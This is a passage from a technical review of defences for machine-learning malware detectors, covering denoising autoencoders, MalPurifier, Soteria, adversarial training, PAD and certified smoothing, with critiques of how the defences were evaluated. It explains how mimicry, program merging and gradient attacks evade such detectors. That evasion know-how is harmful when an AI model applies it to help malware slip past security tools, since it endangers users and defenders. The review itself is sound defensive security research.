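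Li and colleagues suggest that the ensemble fails because its members can't withstand these attacks. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, give a theoretical version of this argument. They compare a network's scores on attacked malware with those of an ideal network. For an ensemble of *l* networks whose errors tend to go in the same direction, they derive

ensemble error ≥ (error of the best member) / *l*.

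An ensemble of five can therefore have as little as a fifth of its best member's error, but the inequality sets no upper limit on the ensemble's error. If the members are weak, the ensemble may be no better. The inequality is consistent with the drop but doesn't explain it, because a single network with a DAE still caught 85.5% of the malware.

Part of the difference may come from the test. The maximum-norm attack ran for 100 steps and moved every feature by 0.01 in each. An absent feature needs a net upward movement of about 50 steps before it rounds up to 1, which leaves few steps to reverse early moves in the wrong direction. If the averaged gradients of five networks keep a steadier direction than the gradients of one, a short attack would work better against the ensemble. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

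Li and Li later ran the maximum-norm attack for 1,000 steps against an adversarially trained network much like the 2020 one. It detected 74.1% of the malware, about the same as the ensemble had under the shorter attack. The comparison is rough because they had trained a new network with slightly different settings, but it suggests that the original 90.4% was partly due to the attack stopping early, and that adversarial training's lead over the ensemble may be smaller than it looks. They didn't repeat the test on the networks with a DAE.

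### The autoencoder's share of the protection

Without adversarial training, the DAE helps against white-box attacks that almost completely defeat the plain network, but these attacks still succeed more often than not. The network with the DAE detects 35.5% of the malware after the Grosse attack and 40.9% after mimicry, compared with 0% and 11.6% for the plain network. It does much better against some attacks that change many features, but almost two thirds of the malware still evades it under the maximum-norm attack.

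Some of this protection may come from training on simulated attacks rather than from denoising itself. The framework's reconstruction error includes attacked vectors as well as randomly damaged ones, and Li and colleagues describe no separate training procedure for the network that has only a DAE. If they trained that network in the same way, its training also included simulated attacks, and a DAE trained on random noise alone might do worse.

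When combined with adversarial training, the DAE helps most against attacks that change a few well-chosen features. It raises the score by about 20 points against the Grosse attack and BCA, and by 12 against the one-feature version of PGD. Apart from mimicry, these are the attacks that adversarial training handles worst, and Li and colleagues point out that training on the Adam attack is unlikely to include such small changes. The DAE may help here because salt-and-pepper noise also leaves most of the vector intact. Against the three versions of PGD that change many features at once, the DAE lowers the score by two to five points.

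Against white-box mimicry, the DAE adds almost nothing to adversarial training. The increase from 68.25% to 69.13% is seven apps out of 800, which could easily be chance. The further rise to 79.75% comes from using five networks. The DAE's small effect fits the theory that denoising can't help much once a malicious vector lies close to benign ones, but it differs from the HashTran-DNN result, where the DAE helped most against mimicry. That detector had a filter for badly rebuilt programs, and its attacker could neither remove features nor see the defence.

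The gain of 20 points also depends on how well adversarial training resists attacks, and later attacks have often evaded it. When Li and Li let an attacker combine four versions of PGD over several rounds, detection by the adversarially trained network fell to 15%. In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used their σ-binary attack on two other adversarially trained detectors without limiting the number of changes, and it succeeded on 99.5% and 96.6% of the malware. Neither study included a network that combined adversarial training with a DAE, so it is unknown how much of the combination's advantage would remain under these attacks.

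## Experiments with an autoencoder placed before or beside the classifier

Training a denoising autoencoder (DAE) together with a classifier changes the classifier's weights. A defender who already has a working classifier may prefer to leave it unchanged and add a separate autoencoder. The autoencoder can be placed before the classifier to repair each vector, which is called purification. It can also run beside the classifier and flag any vector it rebuilds badly.

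### Repairing the input or raising an alarm

Let *f* be the detector, *r* the autoencoder and **x′** the vector that arrives. With purification, the label is *f*(*r*(**x′**)), so the detector never receives the original vector. With an alarm, the detector labels **x′** itself, and the defence also checks whether

‖*r*(**x′**) − **x′**‖² > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the defender sets. If the alarm goes off for a program that the detector labels benign, the defender can treat the program as malicious, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call the conservative option, or hold it back for further analysis.

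An attacker who knows that an autoencoder repairs inputs before classification needs a feature vector that the classifier labels benign after the repair. If the autoencoder instead runs beside the classifier and flags inputs it reconstructs poorly, the attacker needs a vector that the classifier labels benign without any repair and that the autoencoder can reconstruct accurately.

The ideal denoiser from the toy example can be placed either before or beside the classifier. It models only the typical malware (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the typical benign app (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). In the table, the alarm threshold is 1.2.

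| Features added to the malware | Reconstruction error | Result with the purifier | Result with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | Malicious | Malicious |
| *e* | 1.00 | Malicious | Malicious |
| *e*, *d* | 1.65 | Malicious | Alarm |
| *e*, *d*, *f* | 1.65 | Benign | Alarm |

As before, the third addition defeats the purifier, but the rebuilt vector differs enough from the input to set off the alarm. The alarm also causes more false alarms than the purifier does. If each feature of a real benign app has a 10% chance of differing from the typical one, the alarm goes off for about 11% of benign apps, while with the purifier the detector flags fewer than 1%. Neither defence helps if the attacker can also hide *a* and *b* and copy the typical benign app exactly.

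### Alarms based on reconstruction error

The simplest detector is trained only on benign programs. In *A Model for Detecting Malware Adversarial Samples Based on Anomaly Detection Technology* (2022), Ma, Ding and Qian trained an autoencoder on 15,840 benign Windows files and set the detection threshold at the average reconstruction error on those files. They tested it on four sets of 150 altered malicious files mixed with 1,500 benign ones, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the best settings, it was between 0.68 and 0.76, too low for practical use.

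Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that trained DAEs and classifiers jointly, introduced FD-VAE in *Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks*. It combines the results of a variational autoencoder (VAE) and an ordinary neural network, which both examine the program. FD stands for "feature disentangle", because training separates the features of benign programs from those of malicious ones. The VAE uses reconstruction error to tell benign programs from altered malware. Although the VAE acts as an alarm, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, count FD-VAE among the defences that change the classifier itself.

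Zhou and colleagues later tested FD-VAE as a rival to their own defence, *MalPurifier*, so their results may not show FD-VAE at its best. Still, its error rates were high even without an attack. On Drebin, FD-VAE missed 23.3% of the malware, compared with 8.07% for a plain network. On Androzoo apps from 2021, it flagged 11.26% of the benign apps, compared with 0.32% for the plain network.

In white-box attacks on Drebin, FD-VAE flagged 76% of the malware when the attack changed all features by equal amounts, but 5% or less when attacks changed one feature at a time. Small changes probably add too little to the reconstruction error to exceed the detection threshold. The unhashed DAE that Li, Baral and colleagues tested in 2018 had the same weakness. Results also differed a lot between the two datasets, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the threshold's dependence on the training data.

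### An alarm for control-flow graphs

In 2020, Alasmary, Abusnaina and colleagues published *Soteria*, a detector for malware that infects internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. Soteria represents a program as a control-flow graph, in which nodes are blocks of code and connections are the paths execution can take from one block to another. Code that can never be reached doesn't appear in the graph, so appending unused bytes to the file doesn't help an attacker.

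To turn the graph into numbers, Soteria labels the nodes once by their number of connections and once by their distance from the program's entry point. For each labelling, it takes ten random walks through the graph and counts short sequences of labels along the way. The 500 most useful sequences from each labelling make up a vector of 1,000 numbers.

Soteria's autoencoder is trained on unaltered programs, both benign and malicious, to reconstruct these vectors. It widens each vector to 3,000 numbers before narrowing it again, so unlike most autoencoders it doesn't have to compress its input. Such a network could learn to copy every input, which would make it useless for detecting altered programs, but in the tests it reconstructed vectors from altered programs noticeably worse than those from unaltered ones. The threshold for a vector's reconstruction error is the mean error on the training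 programs plus one standard deviation. Soteria flags a program if at least half of its vectors exceed this threshold.

The dataset had 13,798 malicious and 3,016 benign programs. To simulate attacks, Alasmary and colleagues merged each test program with a small, medium or large program from another class so that only the original code would run. The alarm flagged 97.79% of the 30,078 merged programs. It also flagged 6.16% of the unaltered test programs, but those flagged were all malware from one family, and none of the 600 benign programs were flagged.

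The 97.79% includes many cases that aren't evasion as defined here, because almost three quarters of the merged programs imitated a malware family, and some of those started out benign. Of the 8,226 malicious programs merged with benign ones, the alarm caught 95.1%. Soteria's classifier labelled 289 of the rest benign, so 3.5% evaded the whole system. An attacker would choose the largest benign program in the dataset. With that program, the alarm caught only 85% and 10.5% evaded both stages, because a large benign program contributes most of the merged graph, which then looks more like an ordinary benign one.

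The detector is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. With the threshold at the mean, it flagged every merged program but also over 60% of the unaltered ones. At two standard deviations above the mean, it flagged no programs of either kind. A modest change in the software it receives could therefore make a well-chosen threshold miss merged programs or flag too many unaltered ones.

Alasmary and colleagues assume an attacker who knows Soteria's design but can't predict its features, since the random walks differ each time. They conclude from their results that such an attacker can't produce practical adversarial examples. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the programs to merge by size and never searched for one that would keep the reconstruction error low. An attacker could simulate the walks many times and work with the average. They also acknowledge that obfuscation,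 which disguises code to make it harder to analyse, can hide parts of the graph.

### How MalPurifier learns to repair malware

*MalPurifier* puts a DAE in front of a trained classifier. Zhou and colleagues posted the paper in December 2023 and later revised it; the results below come from the revision. The classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units, trains only on unaltered apps, and stays fixed while the DAE trains. The DAE's encoder and decoder each have two layers of 600 units, and the DAE trains differently on malware than on benign apps.

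The attack on the training malware tries to change the classifier's internal representation of the app. It searches for a permitted **x′** that maximises the mean squared difference between *F*(**x**) and *F*(**x′**), where *F* gives the outputs of one of the classifier's inner layers. It starts from a random alteration, follows the gradient, then rounds the result to zeros and ones. The first batch of malware is left unaltered, and the attack gets stronger with each subsequent batch. Zhou and colleagues hope that this range of strengths will prepare the DAE for unseen attacks, whether they change a few features or many. Because the attack doesn't aim for the benign side of the classifier, some of the altered samples may have unusual internal representations without looking benign to the classifier.

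Benign apps instead get light random noise that flips each feature with a probability of 0.001. With 10,000 features, about ten change per app, and nearly all are additions because most of the vector is zeros. The noise is meant to stop the DAE from reconstructing harmless but slightly unusual apps as malware.

The DAE, *r*, then learns to recover the original vectors by minimising

*L* = ½ (average of (**x** − *r*(**x′**))²) + ½ (average of (*F*(**x**) − *F*(*r*(**x′**)))²).

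The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second compares the classifier's inner layer for the original and the repaired vector. Suppose one repair of the toy malware (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) wrongly removes *a*, and another wrongly adds *f*. Both get one feature wrong, so their reconstruction errors are equal. But the toy detector's score drops by 2 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second. The toy detector has no inner layer, but if we use its score instead, the second term penalises the loss of *a* about six times as heavily as the addition of *f*.

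Zhou and colleagues describe this training as independent of class labels, and the loss does not use them, but the labels determine which apps are attacked and which are given random noise. Only malware is therefore heavily altered during training, so the DAE is likely to resist more attacks but also to cause more false alarms on unusual benign apps.

### The cost on unaltered apps

Zhou and colleagues tested the defence on 5,560 malicious and 47,770 benign Drebin apps, and on about 11,000 apps of each kind, all from 2021, taken from Androzoo, a large archive of Android apps. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained on examples generated with the Adam version of projected gradient descent (PGD).

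| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Benign apps flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Plain network | 98.72% | 0.51% | 8.07% |
| Drebin | MalPurifier | 97.00% | 2.55% | 7.05% |
| Drebin | Adversarial training | 95.84% | 4.01% | 5.47% |
| Androzoo | Plain network | 99.23% | 0.32% | 1.22% |
| Androzoo | MalPurifier | 98.57% | 2.30% | 0.59% |
| Androzoo | Adversarial training | 97.95% | 3.54% | 0.59% |

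Accuracy falls by less than two percentage points, but the false positive rate rises fivefold on Drebin and sevenfold on Androzoo. Zhou and colleagues call the new rates low and acceptable. They are lower than the rates for this form of adversarial training, but still high for an app store. Training is fairly quick, however, taking 750 seconds on Drebin compared with 592 for the plain network.

### Detection under attack

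In the first tests, an automatic tool applied eight kinds of obfuscation, including encrypting text in the code and renaming classes, without using the detector. On Drebin, the plain network flagged at most 0.34% of the obfuscated malware, while MalPurifier flagged all of it. On Androzoo, MalPurifier flagged at least 95% for seven of the eight kinds.

The plain network's near-total failure is surprising, because one of the eight methods mainly alters image files, and the features don't describe images. The tool may have changed some of the features when it rebuilt the apps. If MalPurifier learned to treat these changes as signs of malware, it could also flag benign apps whose developers obfuscate their code to protect it from copying. Running benign apps through the same tool would show whether MalPurifier flags them.

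In the grey-box tests, where the attacker didn't know about the purifier, MalPurifier flagged at least 90.91% of the malware on Drebin and 99.24% on Androzoo.

The table shows the share of malware flagged in the white-box tests. The salt-and-pepper attack adds more noise until the label flips, and the pointwise attack then undoes as many of those changes as possible without flipping the label back. The next two attacks combine three versions of PGD, one by keeping the best final result and the other by choosing the best version at every step. AutoAttack is a set of standard attacks from image research. The "orthogonal" attacks are designed to stop the changes aimed at the classifier from cancelling those aimed at the purifier.

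| White-box attack | Plain, Drebin | MalPurifier, Drebin | Plain, Androzoo | MalPurifier, Androzoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.93% | 95.08% | 98.78% | 99.41% |
| Grosse attack | 0% | 90.91% | 0% | 99.37% |
| BCA | 0% | 90.91% | 0% | 99.37% |
| PGD, one feature per step | 0% | 99.72% | 0% | 99.41% |
| PGD, in proportion to the slopes | 9.83% | 95.08% | 62.96% | 97.75% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 0% | 95.08% | 0% | 99.41% |
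| Fast gradient sign, random rounding | 0% | 95.08% | 0% | 99.41% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0% | 100% | 89.47% | 99.41% |
| Pointwise | 0% | 99.72% | 71.56% | 99.37% |
| Best of three PGD attacks, one or more runs | 0% | 95.08% | 0% | 97.44% |
| Best PGD attack at each step | 0% | 95.08% | 0% | 99.41% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 96.94% | 0.54% | 99.41% |
| Five orthogonal attacks | Not run | 95.08% each | Not run | 99.41% each |

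The lowest rates are 90.91% on Drebin and 97.44% on Androzoo. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the purifier can recover the original malware accurately even if the attacker knows about it. (The false negative rate on unaltered Drebin apps implies that MalPurifier flags 92.95% of malware, not 95.08%, so the two tests probably used different versions of the purifier or different apps.)

### Whether the white-box attacks were strong enough

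These results are less remarkable than they look, because the attacks seem weaker than the term "white-box" implies. In 11 of the 17 tests on each dataset, MalPurifier's detection rate is the same with and without the attack to two decimal places. The Drebin test set has about 1,100 malicious apps, so one app would change the rate by 0.09 points. The attacks therefore did not change the number of detected apps in those tests.

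An innocent explanation is that the DAE turns every altered vector back into something close to the original, so the classifier catches and misses the same malware as before the attack. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared the features that attacks changed with those the purifier changed back, and on Drebin the two shares differed by at most 12.2 percentage points in any feature group.

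But gradient masking, in which the attacks find no useful gradient to follow, would produce the same numbers. The DAE uses sigmoid units, whose output *p* lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). An output of 0.001 gives a slope of about 0.001. A DAE whose outputs are very close to 0 or 1 could therefore shrink the gradient almost to nothing before it reaches the input.

Several results suggest that the attacks were weak. On Drebin, four attacks raised the detection rate above the 95.08% measured without an attack, so MalPurifier caught some malware that it had missed before the malware was altered. A real attacker would not alter malware that already evaded detection. Salt-and-pepper noise raised the rate to 100%, which suggests that the purifier tends to reconstruct any heavily altered input as malware.

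PGD with one feature per step should do at least as well as BCA, since it can also remove features, but 99.72% of the malware was still detected after PGD, compared with 90.91% after BCA. On both datasets, AutoAttack's grey-box and white-box results are identical for all five defences tested in both settings. One would expect this if AutoAttack targeted only the classifier each time.

The settings of the version of PGD that moves features in proportion to their slopes raise another doubt. Zhou and colleagues gave it 200 steps of size 0.005 in the white-box tests. *PAD* (2023), a defence without an autoencoder from which they took some of their attacks, rescales each gradient to length 1, so that the step size is the distance moved. If Zhou and colleagues did the same, the vector could move by at most

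200 × 0.005 = 1,

measured as a straight-line distance. Flipping one feature from 0 to 1 uses up all of that. Rounding at 0.5 stretches it a little, because moving four features by 0.5 each is also a distance of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. The attack could therefore change at most four of the 10,000 features. In the grey-box tests, the same attack had 100 steps of 0.5, for a total distance of up to 50, so the attacker with full knowledge had a fiftieth of the reach of the one who didn't know about the purifier.

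If the gradients were not rescaled, the distance the attack could move a sample depends on their size, and masked gradients could shorten it further. A short distance would fit the results on the undefended network, where this attack left 63% of the Androzoo malware detected while eight other attacks reduced detection to zero. The objection doesn't apply to the maximum-norm version, whose 500 steps of 0.002 could move every feature by 1.

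None of this proves that better gradient attacks would succeed. Mimicry attacks are better evidence because they don't need gradients. Zhou and colleagues report in their discussion of limitations that MalPurifier flagged at most 60% of the malware after such an attack. Detection fell further when the attacker had more benign apps to imitate. They explain that the DAE tends to rebuild such malware as benign, which is what the toy denoiser did after the third addition.

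Evasive vectors therefore exist for at least 40% of the malware in that test. The best white-box attack under the same rules would do at least as well as mimicry, so MalPurifier's detection rate can fall below 90.91% when the attacker has full knowledge. Mimicry, which does not use gradients, also did far better than the gradient attacks, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. This does not prove masking here, since mimicry may have changed more features than some of the gradient attacks could.

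The purifier still helps against gradient attacks that haven't been adapted to it. Those attacks will usually fail, whereas the plain network flagged almost nothing under most of them. Mimicry also takes more preparation, because the attacker needs suitable benign apps to copy. But other defences may resist mimicry better. *PAD* still flagged 81% of the Drebin malware after mimicry with 30 benign apps, though its attacker didn't know about one part of the defence. The 2025 re-test by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, who ran their attacks for up to 10,000 steps, included neither MalPurifier nor FD-VAE.

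### Other purifiers and other classifiers

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the DAE with a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN), a diffusion model, and principal component analysis, which keeps only the main directions in which the data vary. All of them did about equally well on unaltered apps. The GAN was slightly more accurate than the DAE on Drebin (97.27% against 97.00%), as was the diffusion model on Androzoo (98.89% against 98.57%).

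The differences appeared under five white-box attacks, where the DAE kept the detection rate on Drebin at 95.08% or higher, while some of the alternatives dropped to 0% under several attacks. This is evidence that passing a vector through a model of normal apps gives little protection alone. It is weaker evidence that a DAE is the best kind of model for the job. Principal component analysis, for example, isn't trained to undo damage, which may be why it failed. The comparison also relies on attacks from the same white-box tests, so a purifier could look better merely because it hides its gradients.

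A separate test attached the same DAE, without retraining it, to four other classifiers: a support vector machine, which weighs features much as Drebin's own classifier does, and three neural networks of different designs. The DAE raised detection under attack by at least 30 percentage points for three of the four. For the fourth, a recurrent network, the smallest gain was 8 points, but under the pointwise attack its detection rate rose from 0% to 99.72% on the Drebin dataset. The DAE's repairs therefore also help classifiers other than the network whose inner layer it had learned to match.

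### Attacks that change an app's structure

In the last experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the Drebin features with a description of how an app's functions call one another. They grouped the calls by software package, estimated how likely a call from one package is to lead to each of the others, and reduced the resulting table to ten numbers per app. They retrained every defence on these numbers.

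The next five attacks modified the app itself. Four treated the detector as a black box and could query it up to ten times per app. The fifth, HRAT, used full knowledge of a graph-based detector and could make up to 50 modifications. An attempt counted as a failure if the modified app crashed or could not be packaged, a stricter rule than in most studies of feature vectors.

| Attack | Plain, Drebin | FD-VAE, Drebin | MalPurifier, Drebin | MalPurifier, Androzoo |
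|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 8.08% | 64.70% | 79.74% | 78.71% |
| MAB | 15.71% | 70.07% | 90.88% | 92.04% |
| AdvDroidZero | 10.40% | 60.44% | 87.85% | 81.31% |
| EvadeDroid | 14.38% | 73.74% | 92.38% | 94.38% |
| HRAT | 15.36% | 61.74% | 92.08% | 81.31% |

MalPurifier did best in every case, with detection rates from 78.71% to 94.38%. FD-VAE came second in most cases, well ahead of both kinds of adversarial training, which flagged between 8% and 21% of the malware on Drebin. Unlike most tests of autoencoder defences, these used working programs and features other than Drebin's, and MalPurifier remained effective.

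Two features of the test favour MalPurifier. Its DAE also trained on 500 obfuscated apps, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention giving the rivals similar training. The attacks were also limited to ten queries, which may be too few to learn how a purified detector behaves. Attacks that learn from the detector's answers should beat random guessing, yet random changes did the most damage on both datasets. Ten queries were enough to defeat the plain network, so the purifier at least makes the attacker's work harder. The paper doesn't describe adapting HRAT to the purifier, so its results provide little evidence about an attacker who takes the purifier into account.

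### The authors' view of adaptive attackers

Zhou and colleagues accept that an attacker with full knowledge could get around MalPurifier. The purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, so an attacker might craft malware that the DAE does not repair. They suggest the attacker could hide a tiny malicious function in otherwise benign software, or find inputs that make the DAE produce a distorted vector that the classifier mislabels. Possible remedies they propose are using several different purifiers or repeating the purification. They maintain that the method still makes detectors substantially harder to evade, with little overhead.

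They also argue that the DAE should handle attacks nobody has invented yet, because it moves an altered vector back toward known clean data if the attack moved the vector away from that data. Mimicry doesn't meet this condition, since it moves malware toward clean benign data. Several purifiers might give different results for a vector that lies between malware and benign apps, and that difference could serve as an alarm.

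## Experiments with defences that do not use autoencoders

An autoencoder is worth adding only if it protects better than simpler defences do. The most common alternative is adversarial training, which Li and colleagues also combined with a DAE. Other defences hide features at random, combine the predictions of several networks by voting, flag suspicious inputs by other means, or come with a mathematical proof of robustness.

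### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights *θ* that make the average loss on the training programs small. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the worst version of each program that the attacker could produce. With *S*(**x**, *M*) again standing for the vectors within the attacker's reach, the aim is

min<sub>*θ*</sub> average of [ (1 − *λ*) *L*(**x**, *y*) + *λ* max<sub>**x′** ∈ *S*(**x**, *M*)</sub> *L*(**x′**, *y*) ],

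where *λ*, often 0.5, sets how much the attacks count. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Al-Dujaili and colleagues put malware detection in this form in 2018.

If training found the highest loss that any permitted change to a malicious program could produce, and reduced it below the level at which the label flips, no permitted change to that program would evade detection. But finding the combination of zeros and ones that produces the highest loss is computationally infeasible in general. Developers therefore train against one particular attack, which lowers the loss only around the vectors that this attack finds.

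The toy detector shows what can go wrong. Suppose the training attack always adds *d*, *e* and *f* together. The network can learn to catch the result by adding the term

4 × max(0, *a* + *b* + *d* + *e* + *f* − 4)

to its score. The term is 4 if an app has all five features and zero otherwise. Malware with all three additions now scores 3.0 instead of −1.0, so the training attack fails every time. Malware with only *d* and *e* added still scores −0.2 and passes as benign.

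Real networks behave similarly. According to *PAD*, the networks that Al-Dujaili and colleagues hardened did not withstand attacks they had not been trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on an attack that changes many features, and it did worst against mimicry and attacks that change only a few.

### Adversarial training on whole programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained on altered Windows programs instead of altered vectors. Their main network, MalConv, reads up to two megabytes of a file's raw bytes and needs no feature list. They used three white-box attacks meant to preserve a program's behaviour. One moves pieces of code, one replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and one appends bytes to the file.

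Time was the main obstacle. The instruction-replacing attack had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per program in earlier work, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. For training, Lucas and colleagues limited the code-moving and instruction-replacing attacks to ten rounds. They also sped up the code and ran more than 140 processes in parallel. These changes reduced the time for a pass to between one and ten days.

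The networks were tested on 100 malicious programs, and the code-moving and instruction-replacing attacks ran for up to 200 rounds. The detection threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after a full pass of training.

| Training | Moved code | Replaced instructions | Appended bytes | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
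| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| On moved code, average of four settings | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| On all three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

The best networks trained on a single attack cut that attack's success rate to 5% for moved code, 6% for replaced instructions and 30% for appended bytes. Protection carried over only partly to other attacks. Training on moved code helped against replaced instructions, a similar kind of change, but much less against appended bytes. The network trained on all three attacks flagged 49% of malware altered by other methods, compared with 23% for the original network.

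Training on code moved at random lowered the code-moving attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, whereas training on code moved to fool the network lowered it to 13%. This fits the theory that resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, and is a reason to doubt DAEs trained on random noise alone.

However, weaker versions of an attack were enough for training. Networks trained on files that grew by 1% also resisted attacks that enlarged files by 5%. Training on larger amounts of appended content reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17%. Lucas and colleagues also tried changing the most influential bytes without keeping the program functional. This gave some protection against all three attacks, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 86%.

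*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), by some of the same authors, returned to the problem of training time. This was still a practical problem for Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), who left adversarial training out of the comparison of 30 Windows detectors in *EXE-Bench* because the fastest version they found in earlier work needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 programs.

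### Hiding features at random

Random feature nullification, one of the defences HashTran-DNN was compared with, requires much less computation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, tested it on 10,000 features from Windows event logs, against an attacker who could add up to ten features. They compared it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training only.

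| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Dropout | 93.2% | 14.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 26.1% |
| Nullification of 80% of features | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| Nullification and adversarial training | 94.8% | 68.8% |

With 80% of the features hidden, about two of the attacker's ten additions reach the network on average. The malware loses 80% of its own features too, but accuracy barely drops.

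Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that an attacker cannot craft malware specifically against such a network. They reason that nobody can compute a gradient through a random choice that has not yet been made. Their attacker guessed which features would be hidden and computed the gradient for that guess, but a better attacker could average the gradients over many guesses and add the features that help most often. The defence also did poorly in the HashTran-DNN experiments, although the attacker there worked on a surrogate model.

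### Ensembles and distillation

In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested three defences on features that Microsoft's researchers recorded while running 2.37 million files in an emulator. The attacker knew all the classifier's weights and changed one of 50,000 features at a time, adding features typical of benign programs or removing features typical of malware.

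An ensemble of networks that decided by majority vote resisted the attacks best. Five networks did better than three, but the defender has to train and run all of them. Distillation came second. A network trained with a penalty on large weights, meant to make its output change more gradually, was easier to attack than the undefended network. None of the three defences greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered files.

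Removing features was the more effective attack against most of the networks. Stokes and colleagues assume that malware authors could rewrite their code to do without those features, but they didn't build any such programs.

Gradient masking may also partly explain the result for distillation. During distillation, the softmax function divides the network's scores by a number *T*, called the temperature. With *T* = 10, the network has to produce scores ten times as large to reach the same probabilities. The defender then sets *T* back to 1 for use, so the probabilities move very close to 0 or 1 and the slopes shrink. Multiplying the toy detector's score by 20 had the same effect but removed no evasive vectors. Stokes and colleagues chose features either at random or by the slopes of the network under attack. They report no attack through a surrogate model, which could have revealed masking.

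### A convex alarm beside the classifier

*PAD* combines adversarial training with an alarm. A defence that uses reconstruction error could do the same with an autoencoder, but the alarm in *PAD* is a second neural network, which gives each vector a score *ψ*(**x**). If the score is above a threshold and the classifier's label is "benign", the system outputs "not sure" and the program needs further analysis. If the classifier's label is "malicious", the system keeps that label.

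The alarm score is a convex function, which means that it curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. The purpose is to make the inner maximum of adversarial training easier to find. An attacker who knows about the alarm wants a high classification loss and a low alarm score, and so looks for the vector that maximises

*L*(**x′**) − *λψ*(**x′**),

where *λ* is now the weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. The loss of a deep network can have many peaks, and a gradient attack may stop at a low one. Subtracting a steep enough bowl leaves a single peak. For example, suppose the loss along some direction is sin *t* and the alarm score is *t*². The curvature of the difference is −sin *t* − 2*λ*, which is negative everywhere once *λ* exceeds ½. The surface then has only one peak, and following the gradient leads to it.

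The classifier uses smooth units to meet the conditions of the proof, because the slope of the usual units jumps at zero. Training runs three versions of projected gradient descent side by side and, at each step, keeps whichever result is best for the attacker after rounding. The alarm network also trains on vectors in which random noise has set at least half the entries to their maximum.

The proof needs a large *λ*, so it only covers attackers who care a lot about the alarm. The paper acknowledges that with a small *λ* the surface can have many peaks again. The proof also allows fractional feature values, so the best vector of zeros and ones may lie elsewhere.

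In the original tests, 13 attacks ignored the alarm and 18 took it into account. *PAD* kept a detection rate of at least 81.18% under 30 attacks on Drebin and at least 83.45% under 27 attacks on Malscan, another set of Android apps. The exceptions were mimicry attacks that could choose among 30 benign apps on Drebin or 10 on Malscan. Mimicry is therefore the main weakness of *PAD*, as it is of the autoencoder defences. Later attacks on *PAD* were more successful than those in the original tests.

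Accuracy on unaltered apps fell by less than 2.16 percentage points. That figure may not reflect the extra work that "not sure" answers create. The paper suggests a threshold that about 95% of the training programs fall below. If 5% of benign apps exceeded it, an app store that screens 99,000 benign apps would have to take a closer look at up to 4,950 of them.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a given kind and size can alter the label. Most such defences for malware use smoothing, in which a network classifies many damaged or partial copies of a program and the defence returns the majority label.

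RS-Del, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues published in 2023, makes the copies by deleting bytes at random. Its guarantee covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. Suppose each byte disappears with probability *p*, and the attacker makes *r* one-byte edits. With probability *p*<sup>*r*</sup>, the deletion removes every byte that the attacker touched, and the remaining copy could equally have come from the original program. The share of copies that the network labels malicious can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>. If that share was *s* before the attack, the program stays malicious as long as

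*s* − (1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>) > ½.

Even if the network labels every copy malicious, so that *s* is 1, deleting 90% of the bytes protects against at most six edits. Deleting 99% protects against up to 68, and deleting 99.5% against up to 138. Deleting more bytes therefore strengthens the guarantee but leaves the network less of the program to classify. The defender also has to estimate *s* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

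Another family of methods divides the program into chunks, classifies each one separately and counts the votes. DRSM (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed number of chunks, while *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), by Gibert and colleagues, uses chunks of a fixed size. When the chunks are fixed, the method involves no randomness, so its guarantee of robustness is certain. Suppose a program of 1,048,576 bytes is divided into 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes, of which the network labels 20 malicious and 12 benign. An attacker who overwrites one continuous block of 65,536 bytes can affect at most three chunks, so the program is still classified as malicious by at least 17 votes to 15. If the attacker instead appends seven chunks of benign content, about 229,000 bytes, the program is still classified as malicious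 by 20 votes to 19.

These guarantees are much larger than those from random deletion, but they cover a narrower range of changes. With fixed-size chunks, inserting a single byte near the start of the file shifts everything after it, so nearly every chunk changes and the vote count no longer gives a guarantee.

Ponte and colleagues compared 24 smoothed networks with their unsmoothed versions, all trained on Windows programs from 2017 or earlier. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and 1 is perfect. The robustness score averages the detection rate over attacks of increasing size, up to several megabytes of added content. The times are calculated from the speed scores in their paper. MalConv is the network Lucas and colleagues used, and BBDnn is a network that reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file.

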